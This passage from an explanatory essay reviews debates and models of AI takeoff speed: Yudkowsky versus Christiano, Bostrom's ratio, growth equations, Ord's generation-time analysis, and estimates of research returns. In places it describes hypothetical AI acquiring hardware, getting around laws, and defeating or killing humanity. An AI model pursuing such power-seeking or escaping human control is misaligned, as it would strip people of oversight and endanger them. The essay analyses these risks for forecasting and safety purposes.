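By 2013 Yudkowsky had decided that the dispute needed an approach closer to economics. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

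He illustrated the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Such a reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Fermi's pile, k reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. It grew so slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

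Fermi's nuclear pile shows how a small increase in returns can turn a fading process into a growing one, and how heavily the speed of growth depends on the delay between rounds. For AI, that delay is the time needed to produce the next generation. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories would improve slowly, like Fermi's pile, while one that can improve its own software at once would improve much faster, like a pile without the delay. Yudkowsky did not offer the pile as evidence about AI. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance when the reaction would start, but nobody understands intelligence that well.

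He then described what the world might look like with three different levels of return.

| Returns on thinking | What happens |
|---|---|
| Well below 1, an "intelligence fizzle" | AIs as able as the best human scientists accomplish little, because the easy discoveries are gone. Life continues much as before. |
| Slightly above 1, an "intelligence combustion" | AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work. Growth accelerates across the whole economy, and people have some chance to react. |
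| Far above 1 with short delays, an "intelligence explosion" | The first AI with sustainable returns rewrites its software or acquires much more hardware, then designs proteins and soon has nanotechnology. |

The argument that self-improvement would fizzle starts from the fact that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. Suppose an AI's gain is only the logarithm of the work it puts in. A million units of work then give it a gain of six (in base ten). If it adds those six units to the original million and tries again, it still gains almost exactly six, so reinvesting the gain makes almost no difference.

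Yudkowsky replied by pointing to human evolution. If each advance in intelligence required exponentially more effort, evolution should have taken far longer over each one, but the interval from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* was not ten times the interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and natural selection improved its organisation even though the process involves no understanding, so he thought an intelligent designer should do at least as well.

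This evidence counts against the most pessimistic view of returns, at least up to the human level, but it is much weaker evidence about returns above that level. The argument also assumes that the pressure of natural selection was roughly constant. If the pressure was increasing, returns could have diminished without a slowdown appearing in the fossil record. The steps that are hard for engineers may also differ from those that were hard for evolution. Finally, we could only have studied this question on a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence is a biased sample of how hard that process is.

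The paper proposed that people on every side write down their assumed returns as formulas and say which historical observations would refute them. In 2014 Bostrom offered a very general formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the most influential case for a gradual takeoff in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He thought an intelligence explosion very likely and accepted the central thesis of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, but disagreed with Yudkowsky about what would come before the explosion. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. He concluded that very powerful AI should appear before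 overwhelmingly powerful AI, probably years before.

Christiano turned this into a test, under which a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. At the 3% to 4% growth rate he quoted in 2021, doubling takes around twenty years. In a slow takeoff, people would therefore live through several years of growth unlike anything in modern history before growth became faster still.

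In this sense, a "slow" takeoff means that AI changes the world sooner. On the slow view, AI is already earning enormous sums and altering the balance of military power in the years before superintelligence arrives. On the fast view, those years look fairly normal, and economic growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% a year without a period of 30% growth in between. A government planning for the slow case would have less time before the first upheaval but more warning before superintelligence arrives.

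AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, applied the same ratio to the past, looking for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found such cases only before 3000 BC, including one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another most likely between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of world output that early are extremely rough, but the record suggests that very rapid growth has usually followed somewhat less rapid growth, including during the Industrial Revolution.

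Christiano regarded the comparison of humans with chimpanzees as the best argument for a fast takeoff. The two have similar brains, but only humans build power stations. If an AI slightly below the critical level were as useless as a chimpanzee is at engineering, its makers would get little warning. He answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and that scientific ability appeared later almost as a side effect. AI developers want useful systems and will pay for each step towards them, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly. Similarly, he argued that an AI that was mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that was great at it.

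In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, researchers at AI Impacts also looked for reasons to expect a sudden jump, measured by how many years of earlier progress it would equal. No argument had convinced them that a large jump was more likely for AI than for technology in general, where such jumps are very rare, but they noted that many people who had thought about the question disagreed.

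### The exchange of 2021

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay in September 2021, first in a running commentary and then in conversation with him on the chat service Discord. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) often struggle to restate each other's positions, but their main disagreements are clear.

Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have slightly worse predecessors, but denied that their effects would be only slightly smaller. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear pile became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but useless as a source of power. Similarly, nobody had launched a digital currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. His most important example was chimpanzees, which had at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10% of the human impact. He concluded that a small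 change in the design of a mind can produce many new abilities at once. He said Christiano's point about what evolution was selecting for explained why AI might go differently, but gave no positive reason to think that it would.

He also objected to calling an early effect "sooner", because the date of superintelligence is not fixed. People who believe in a slow takeoff generally expect superintelligence later, so they may also expect the first large effects of AI to come later, measured from today. Nor did he hold the view that growth would leap to 3,000%. He expected output to keep rising at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone.

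Part of Yudkowsky's reason was his belief that laws and institutions would prevent moderately capable AI from doing much for the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, but testing and approval took far longer. An AI able to build houses would run into the same rules that keep people from building them now. He thought only an AI powerful enough to get around such obstacles would have a dramatic effect, and by then it would be too late. Christiano replied that there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and that it was unlikely every country would refuse to use AI to make them.

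Christiano asked Yudkowsky to imagine the moment when AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Christiano argued that AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, so the acceleration should be visible while doublings still took months. He saw no reason for AI to overtake them only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. If some AI could take off in a day, a system built years earlier should have been able to take off in a month, and would have done so first. Takeoff would still be fast in Christiano's version. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the later doublings fit into the following year.

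Yudkowsky rejected the underlying assumption that AI progress has a single speed that can be graphed. He expected the decisive AI to be a strange prototype, possibly from a neglected corner of the field. He cited the Wright brothers, who did not have the largest budget for transport research, and DeepMind, which had few competitors when it made its breakthrough with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Christiano thought such neglect would disappear as the stakes grew. He predicted that investment in AI research would reach trillions of dollars, so any promising approach would already have rivals working on it. He conceded that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI in AI research and then suddenly began to.

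Christiano and Yudkowsky tried and failed to settle their disagreement with a bet. Christiano was willing to predict that the value of AI coding assistants would grow smoothly. Yudkowsky said he could not justify being very surprised if the assistants stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. He agreed that 10% growth in world output because of AI would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, but he could not name a comparable event that would support his own scenario well before the end. Christiano thought that someone in this position should not claim that events had proved him right.

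That criticism is sound. A theory that allows for almost any history up to the last few months cannot gain much support from that history. It may still be true, and if it is, years of smooth progress would not be reassuring. Christiano's test also has a weakness, because economic output is a slow and indirect measure of what AI can do. Regulation could hold down growth while AI research accelerated, and an AI or its owners could become unstoppable before any boom appeared in the statistics. The test would then record a fast takeoff even if the AI's abilities had risen gradually.

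### Davidson's model

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson tried to replace such intuitions with a calculation. In his model, the share of human work that AI can do depends on how much computation is used to train it, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As AI takes over more tasks, including tasks in AI research and chip design, computation grows faster and algorithms improve faster.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson's model had about three years passing between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI followed within another year. The review compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where each millimetre is only slightly lower than the one before but the descent as a whole is not gentle.

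Davidson's figures fit the gradual view, since AI that could do a fifth of the world's work would transform the economy before superintelligence arrived. A four-year takeoff was still alarming, because governments usually take much longer than that to negotiate and enforce a treaty. The result also depended on uncertain inputs, above all how much more computation an AI needs to do every job than to do a fifth of them. If the difference is small, takeoff in the model is much faster.

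### Changes of mind and the sudden view in 2025

Few people in this debate changed sides. Hanson still considers it highly unlikely that a fast takeoff will end the world, according to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an introduction to an interview with him. Ben Goertzel, who led the OpenCog project to build a general AI, changed his view more. Reducing Suffering quotes him as saying in 2011 that designs like OpenCog very likely had the properties needed for a hard takeoff. By 2014 he thought a five-minute takeoff "pretty unlikely" and expected a "semi-hard" one, in which an AI would need a few years, and the help of people and institutions, to go from slightly below human level to far above it.

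Yudkowsky changed his mind in the opposite direction from his critics. In the 2021 exchange he said that events between 2015 and 2020 had gone further from Hanson's expectations than he himself had predicted, which he counted as his own mistake. AI had done more with simpler methods than he had expected. He did not come to share Christiano's view, but he granted that powerful AI might come from a profitable field where many companies were competing, and he thought that everyone would die in that case too.

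Two works in 2025 restated the case for a sudden takeoff, now that capable language models existed. In *Foom & Doom*, Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, expected superintelligence to come from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody had yet found, closer to the one in the human brain, and argued that language models would not lead to it. He guessed that once a version of this algorithm did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take no more than about thirty person-years of further research, and that the system would need relatively little hardware.

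The takeoff Byrnes predicts would be sharp even without recursive self-improvement, since people could do the remaining research themselves. If he is right, the second link can hold without relying on the first. He also has an answer to Christiano, which is that investors cannot compete over an approach whose value they do not recognise. But his forecast requires language models to stall well short of superintelligence, so every advance in those models is evidence against it. The human brain proves that some physical system can learn as people do, but we cannot infer from it how much work separates a first crude imitation from something far better.

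Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argued that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would have goals its makers did not choose, and that humanity would lose a conflict with it. The book considers AIs that build more intelligent AIs, but its conclusion requires only that some AI eventually becomes much more capable than humanity. In 2001 Yudkowsky had derived the AI's power directly from the speed of self-improvement. By the 2025 argument, the outcome would be the same whether an AI took a week or ten years to become that capable, unless people used the ten years to stop it.

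## The mathematics of a self-improving loop

Several people have written equations for the improvement loop, some long before the 2008 debate. The equations cannot settle how fast a takeoff would be, but they show which quantities its speed depends on.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's general formula of 2014, from his book *Superintelligence*, gives names to the effort and the difficulty:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

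Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom also sorted takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Other writers use these terms differently. For example, Christiano calls a takeoff of several years slow, but it would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

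Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise during a takeoff, at first because a promising AI would attract money and researchers, and later because the AI would do much of the work itself. He called the point at which the AI's own efforts become the main source of its improvement "crossover". Most technologies are far from crossover, as *Superintelligence 6* illustrates with Google. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom thought that AI would reach crossover and that recalcitrance would probably fall, so he considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely.

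That conclusion depends on how recalcitrance changes as the AI improves. *Don't Fear the Reaper* considers two cases in which an AI's effort to improve itself is roughly proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, doubling intelligence doubles both the effort and the difficulty, so intelligence grows only linearly. This could happen if the AI found the easy improvements first.

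Bostrom's formula doesn't determine which case is right. *What is optimization power, formally?* reports that Bostrom's book, going by its index entries for the term, defines optimization power only through the rate of change and recalcitrance, which the post calls "an empty definition". The complaint is fair when the formula is used for forecasting, because unless someone can measure recalcitrance separately, the formula fits any history. Slow progress would just mean that recalcitrance was high. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes a similar objection to Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, arguing that each leads to a fast takeoff only by assuming that some key part of the process is fast.

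*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to another of Bostrom's critics, points out that Bostrom called his equations "intended for illustration only". One of his example curves reaches infinity after 18 months, but he wrote that its assumptions would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. He only wanted to show that feedback speeds up progress more when the AI does most of the work. A forecast needs a measurable quantity and a rule for how the difficulty rises, and economists already had such equations for research in general.

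### Growth that depends on its own level

The standard model follows a single quantity, A, which grows at a rate that depends on how large it already is:

growth in A per year = k × A^p

Here A^p means A raised to the power p, and k is a constant that sets the pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(p − 1). Each time A doubles, this rate is multiplied by 2^(p − 1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the last.

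| Exponent p | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Growth of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | A straight line |
| ½ | 1.41 times as long | Faster than a straight line, slower than exponential |
| 1 | The same | Exponential, like compound interest |
| 2 | Half as long | Infinite after a finite time |

If p is above 1, the doubling times shrink by the same factor each time, so their sum is finite and infinitely many doublings fit into a limited period. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical asymptote. Mathematicians call this a singularity. In Christiano's example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which corresponds to p = 2.

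Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, doubts that anyone in the field believes A would really become infinite. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation only has to describe part of the growth. Exponential growth is a good model of a young population even though food eventually runs out, and a curve that heads for infinity could likewise fit AI progress well until some limit slows it.

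### From human researchers to AI researchers

To find the exponent for AI research, most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of the new researchers repeat others' work or get in their way. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each time the technology level doubles, the same number of researchers achieve a percentage growth rate 24% lower than before.

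With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in Jones's model is slower than exponential. He attributed the steady growth of real economies to the growing number of people looking for ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing at a stable rate.

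AI could change this because better software would supply more researchers. Suppose that AI can do all the research that people do, and let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI research work that one chip can deliver. The AI workforce is then the number of chips, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

growth in A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If the number of chips is fixed, this is the simple growth equation again, with an exponent p of 1 + λ − β. Doubling software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies progress by 2^λ, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This would be a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration without new chips.

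The ratio r, which measures the returns to research effort, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, provided the effort has been growing steadily. When r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles the AI workforce, which is more than enough to supply the labour for the next doubling. When r is below 1, each round of progress adds less labour than the next round requires.

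Some papers use r for the exponent rather than the ratio λ/β. Ord, for example, defines r as 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 but the exponent is 1.2. Both are above 1 in exactly the same cases, so confusing them does not change whether progress accelerates, but it does change how fast. If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months, the model reaches infinity in about 3.9 years with an exponent of 1.2, but in about 7.5 years with a ratio of 1.2.

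Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adjusts the ratio because research also needs computation for experiments, which stays fixed if the chips do. The model gives labour a weight α (alpha) of less than 1 and defines r as λα/β. If labour counts for half of the research input, the values 0.6 and 0.4 give an r of 0.75 instead of 1.5, and progress slows down. Published ranges for r include values above and below 1, so the choice of α can determine whether the model predicts that progress speeds up or slows down.

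As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the model contradicts Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Even if AI does all the research, the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the AI workforce. The second of Yudkowsky's five links can therefore fail even if the first holds.

### An accelerating case and a slowing one

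In the accelerating case, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Each doubling takes 2^(0.4 − 0.6), or about 0.87, times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the next takes 5.2 months and the one after that 4.5. The infinite series adds up to six months divided by (1 − 0.87), or about 3.9 years using the unrounded ratio.

Swapping the two values makes ideas get harder faster than new labour can compensate. Each doubling then takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so six months becomes 6.9 months and then 7.9. The table compares both cases with a third, in which r is exactly 1 and every doubling takes six months.

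| Time since the start | Efficiency if r = 1.5 | Efficiency if r = 1 | Efficiency if r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.5 times the start | 4 times | 3.7 times |
| 2 years | 38 times | 16 times | 10 times |
| 3 years | 1,800 times | 64 times | 24 times |
| 3½ years | 140,000 times | 128 times | 35 times |
| 4 years | Past the infinite point | 256 times | 50 times |

After a year the three cases are hard to tell apart, especially with the rough measurements available for AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different model. Progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, for instance when a company buys many more chips, and a loop that does amplify itself may at first look like ordinary acceleration. Gains can also be large when r is below 1. In the slowing case, efficiency still rises about a thousandfold in ten years.

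Even the accelerating case takes a long time to reach the speed that Yudkowsky had in mind. The first thousandfold gain takes 2.9 years, the second about nine months, and the third about two months. The fourth takes less than three weeks, but it begins only after efficiency has risen a billionfold. An r above 1 does not show that software has that much room for improvement.

The starting pace matters just as much. With these values of λ and β, the time to the infinite point is always 7.7 times the length of the first doubling. If that doubling took a week instead of six months, the whole process would last less than eight weeks. An r above 1 is therefore not enough to establish a hard takeoff, because r determines whether progress speeds up, but how long the process takes also depends on the starting pace.

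For this reason, Forethought treats the initial speed-up from automating research as a separate input, along with r and the distance to a ceiling on software efficiency. In its simulation, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.5, it falls to 1 after a third of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. If the ceiling is 30 doublings away, a billionfold improvement, and the first doubling takes six months, the fastest doubling takes about two and a half months. Progress therefore never reaches three times its initial speed, whereas it would have become infinitely fast in under four years if r had not fallen.

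Cunningham and colleagues allow the strength of the feedback to vary in any way, so the loop might accelerate for a while and then stop. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the returns change later. An exponent above 1 today is only limited evidence for an explosion.

### What a single quantity leaves out

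In this model, A measures how efficiently software can do a given kind of research, not how intelligent it is. Ord therefore says the equations describe a "labour explosion", with ever more AI researchers of roughly the same quality. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

But adding more labour may not make up for a lack of skill. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits A into efficiency, meaning the research output per chip on tasks AI can already do, and capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

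The tasks in this version depend on one another, so a shortage of one slows the rest. With the degree of dependence that Tadepalli uses, if AI could do half of all research tasks and had unlimited computing power, research output would be only about six times what people produce alone. If AI could do nine tenths of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. The tasks that only people can do eventually limit what efficiency gains alone can achieve, while capability gains alone spread a fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own return, calculated much like r, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, however high one of them is.

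This makes an explosion harder to achieve than the simple model suggests, but it also eases one condition, because AI doesn't have to automate research completely. In Tadepalli's model, some work is always left to people, and an explosion is still possible if their share shrinks fast enough.

Whether progress looks exponential also depends on how it is measured. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, so a program whose rating rises at a steady rate is exponentially improving its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord notes that the test for a singularity depends less on the choice of scale, because if a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. An AI whose average time between mistakes rises to infinity has merely stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. Similarly, software with unlimited computing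 power might still do badly in fields where nobody has a clear way to check its answers.

### A loop that comes in steps

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI immediately started to do slightly better research. In practice, someone has to design, build and test each new version before it can contribute. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* had already made this point in reply to Bostrom's suggestion that a new AI might quickly read everything people have written. It argued that the time it takes to get from one version of the AI to the next, more capable one matters more than how fast the AI can read.

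Ord's analysis centres on this interval, the generation time. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If A instead grows by A² in a single step at the end of each year, it reaches only 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after five years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

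A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds have to shorten quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. Halving the length each time, as in Christiano's example, is quick enough. But if the rounds last one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, but there is no date by which infinitely many have taken place. Ord named the requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many parts.

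The other requirement, that A must not level off, is easy to satisfy. Adding the same small amount each round is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough, whereas no gain per round is large enough if they don't. A rising growth rate is therefore not a sign of a singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than any exponential but still be finite on every future date.

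### Solomonoff's example with a minimum cycle

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) worked out an early version of the loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In his model, the cost of computing halves every four years at first, then every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, and faster still as the artificial community grows. He estimated that ten thousand machines of human ability would eventually cost $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year on more of them, his equations would reach infinity about 11 years later. Spending ten times as much would shorten this to under five years, and spending a tenth as much would lengthen it to more than 21.

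Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He expected the scientific community to grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years, and compared the effect to getting relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, lasers and computers all in one year.

Ord gives a simpler version of the example. AI researchers work on speeding up the computers they run on. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point speed is infinite. In the standard model, this corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, with no duplication and no increase in difficulty.

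Even under such generous assumptions, a minimum cycle time removes the infinity. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because making and testing new chips takes that long. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, as before. The fifth would have taken six weeks but now takes three months, ending at year 4. Computers are then 32 times as fast as at the start. Four more doublings follow in the next year, making them 512 times as fast by year 5.

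| Shortest possible doubling | Speed at year 4 | Speed at year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | – |
| 1 week | 256 times the start | About 10¹⁸ times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 260,000 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times |

Every row follows the same rule until it reaches its minimum, but the outcomes at year 5 differ by a factor of more than ten thousand trillion. Growth in the one-week row would surely hit some physical limit before reaching its year-5 value.

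Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it. Others take months, such as designing a better training process, or decades, such as replacing the machines that print computer chips. The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops also advance. He describes a plausible course in which growth accelerates while AI takes over from people and the cycles shorten, then continues at a very high but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off.

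### What "maximum speed" can mean

When r is above 1, the continuous model has no maximum speed of the kind Yudkowsky's argument relies on, because the speed increases without limit until the equation fails. A model with discrete steps does have a maximum if the rounds of improvement cannot become arbitrarily short. This maximum depends on how much each round improves the AI and how long the shortest useful round takes, so transistor speed matters only if it affects those two quantities.

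Burtsev derives a formula for this limit. In his model, a reproduction number, R, compares the research productivity gained from an improvement with the productivity lost because further progress becomes harder. Like k in Fermi's nuclear pile, R has to be above 1 for the effect of an improvement to grow from one development cycle to the next. Doing more research in each cycle makes the effect grow faster, but only up to a rate of ln R divided by the length of the cycle, where ln is the natural logarithm. If R is 2 and the cycle takes six months, the effect can double at most every six months, however many researchers or chips the developer adds.

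The cycle can span several organisations, since one developer's improvements may help another, whose work later helps the first. Suppose two identical developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7 for their own improvements and 0.4 for those they receive from the other. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but the two together would, because the combined figure is 1.1. In that case the second link holds for the industry as a whole, which gives less support to Yudkowsky's picture of a single AI improving by itself.

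The length of the cycle also explains why the 2001 forecast fits a seed AI better than present-day systems. Yudkowsky's proposed safety device assumed a program that might normally make 1,000 improvements to itself a day, or one every 86 seconds. If each made the program just 0.01% better, and the gains did not shrink, its ability would double in a week. A system that has to train a successor for weeks or months can improve itself far less often. If the shortest useful cycle took three months, a takeoff of hours to weeks would be over before a new generation arrived. A takeoff that fast would have to come from one enormous jump between generations, or from changes that need no retraining.

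A slower loop could still be dangerous. Ord warns that AI could speed research up to a dangerous pace without any explosion, singularity or even continuing acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead worth five years of progress at the old pace.

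## What could slow the loop, and how much

Whether AI research would keep speeding itself up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, how long each generation takes, and how much better software can become. Economists and AI researchers have recently begun to measure these things. Their data are limited, but Yudkowsky had nothing comparable in 2001.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss the main frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and work that simply takes time. Their co-authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. They judge that an explosion could happen despite these frictions, but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*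 (2026) also lists possible frictions between human-level AI and superintelligence, and treats the size of their effects as an open research question.

The frictions would have to slow a very large AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, each day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If an AI as good as an expert needed no more computing power to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

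### Diminishing returns

The most direct evidence on diminishing returns comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 estimated r, the returns to research effort, for computer vision, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models. They fitted Jones's equation to the history of each subfield, measuring research effort by publications and comparing its growth with the fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given standard. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which implies that fully automated research would accelerate in all three. The uncertainty is large, with 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

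Chan and colleagues derive a timetable from these figures by averaging the three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. Efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months, so after nine doublings, or 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. This assumes that AI does all the research from the start, that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

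The λ of 1.40 is odd, since λ cannot exceed 1 in Jones's model. A value of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ is 0.6, the value Forethought uses, and the ratio r stays the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes about three years instead of a year and a half, and requires software to improve about a millionfold rather than a few hundredfold.

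Chan and colleagues point out other weaknesses in the estimates of r. Computing power grew very fast in the years Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from bigger computers. The transformer, for example, improves large training runs much more than small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, r would then be lower than the historical figure. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to use, and including these would raise r.

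Forethought's central value of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who built the model, started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because more efficient training makes AIs more capable as well as cheaper, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software nears its limits. Without the doubling, the final value would be below 1. A comparison by Tadepalli includes a separate estimate of 0.83 for chess programs.

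Progress could therefore accelerate despite diminishing returns, and most of the central estimates suggest that it would. But nearly all of the ranges include values at which progress would slow down.

### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

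Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine how far more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful labour can largely replace scarce computing power, for instance by choosing and designing experiments more carefully, and an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon stop helping, and research would explode only if a fixed team of people could already make faster and faster progress by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

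One estimate of how easily computing power can substitute for researchers uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. When the relative cost of labour rose by 1%, the companies' computing power per employee rose by about 2.6%. On this reading, computing power and researchers are easy to substitute for each other, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion.

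But the companies' largest training runs were growing too. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest of these runs, the price of one experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as if they could not do without the experiments. Under this assumption, Whitfill and Wu's estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments contributes nothing.

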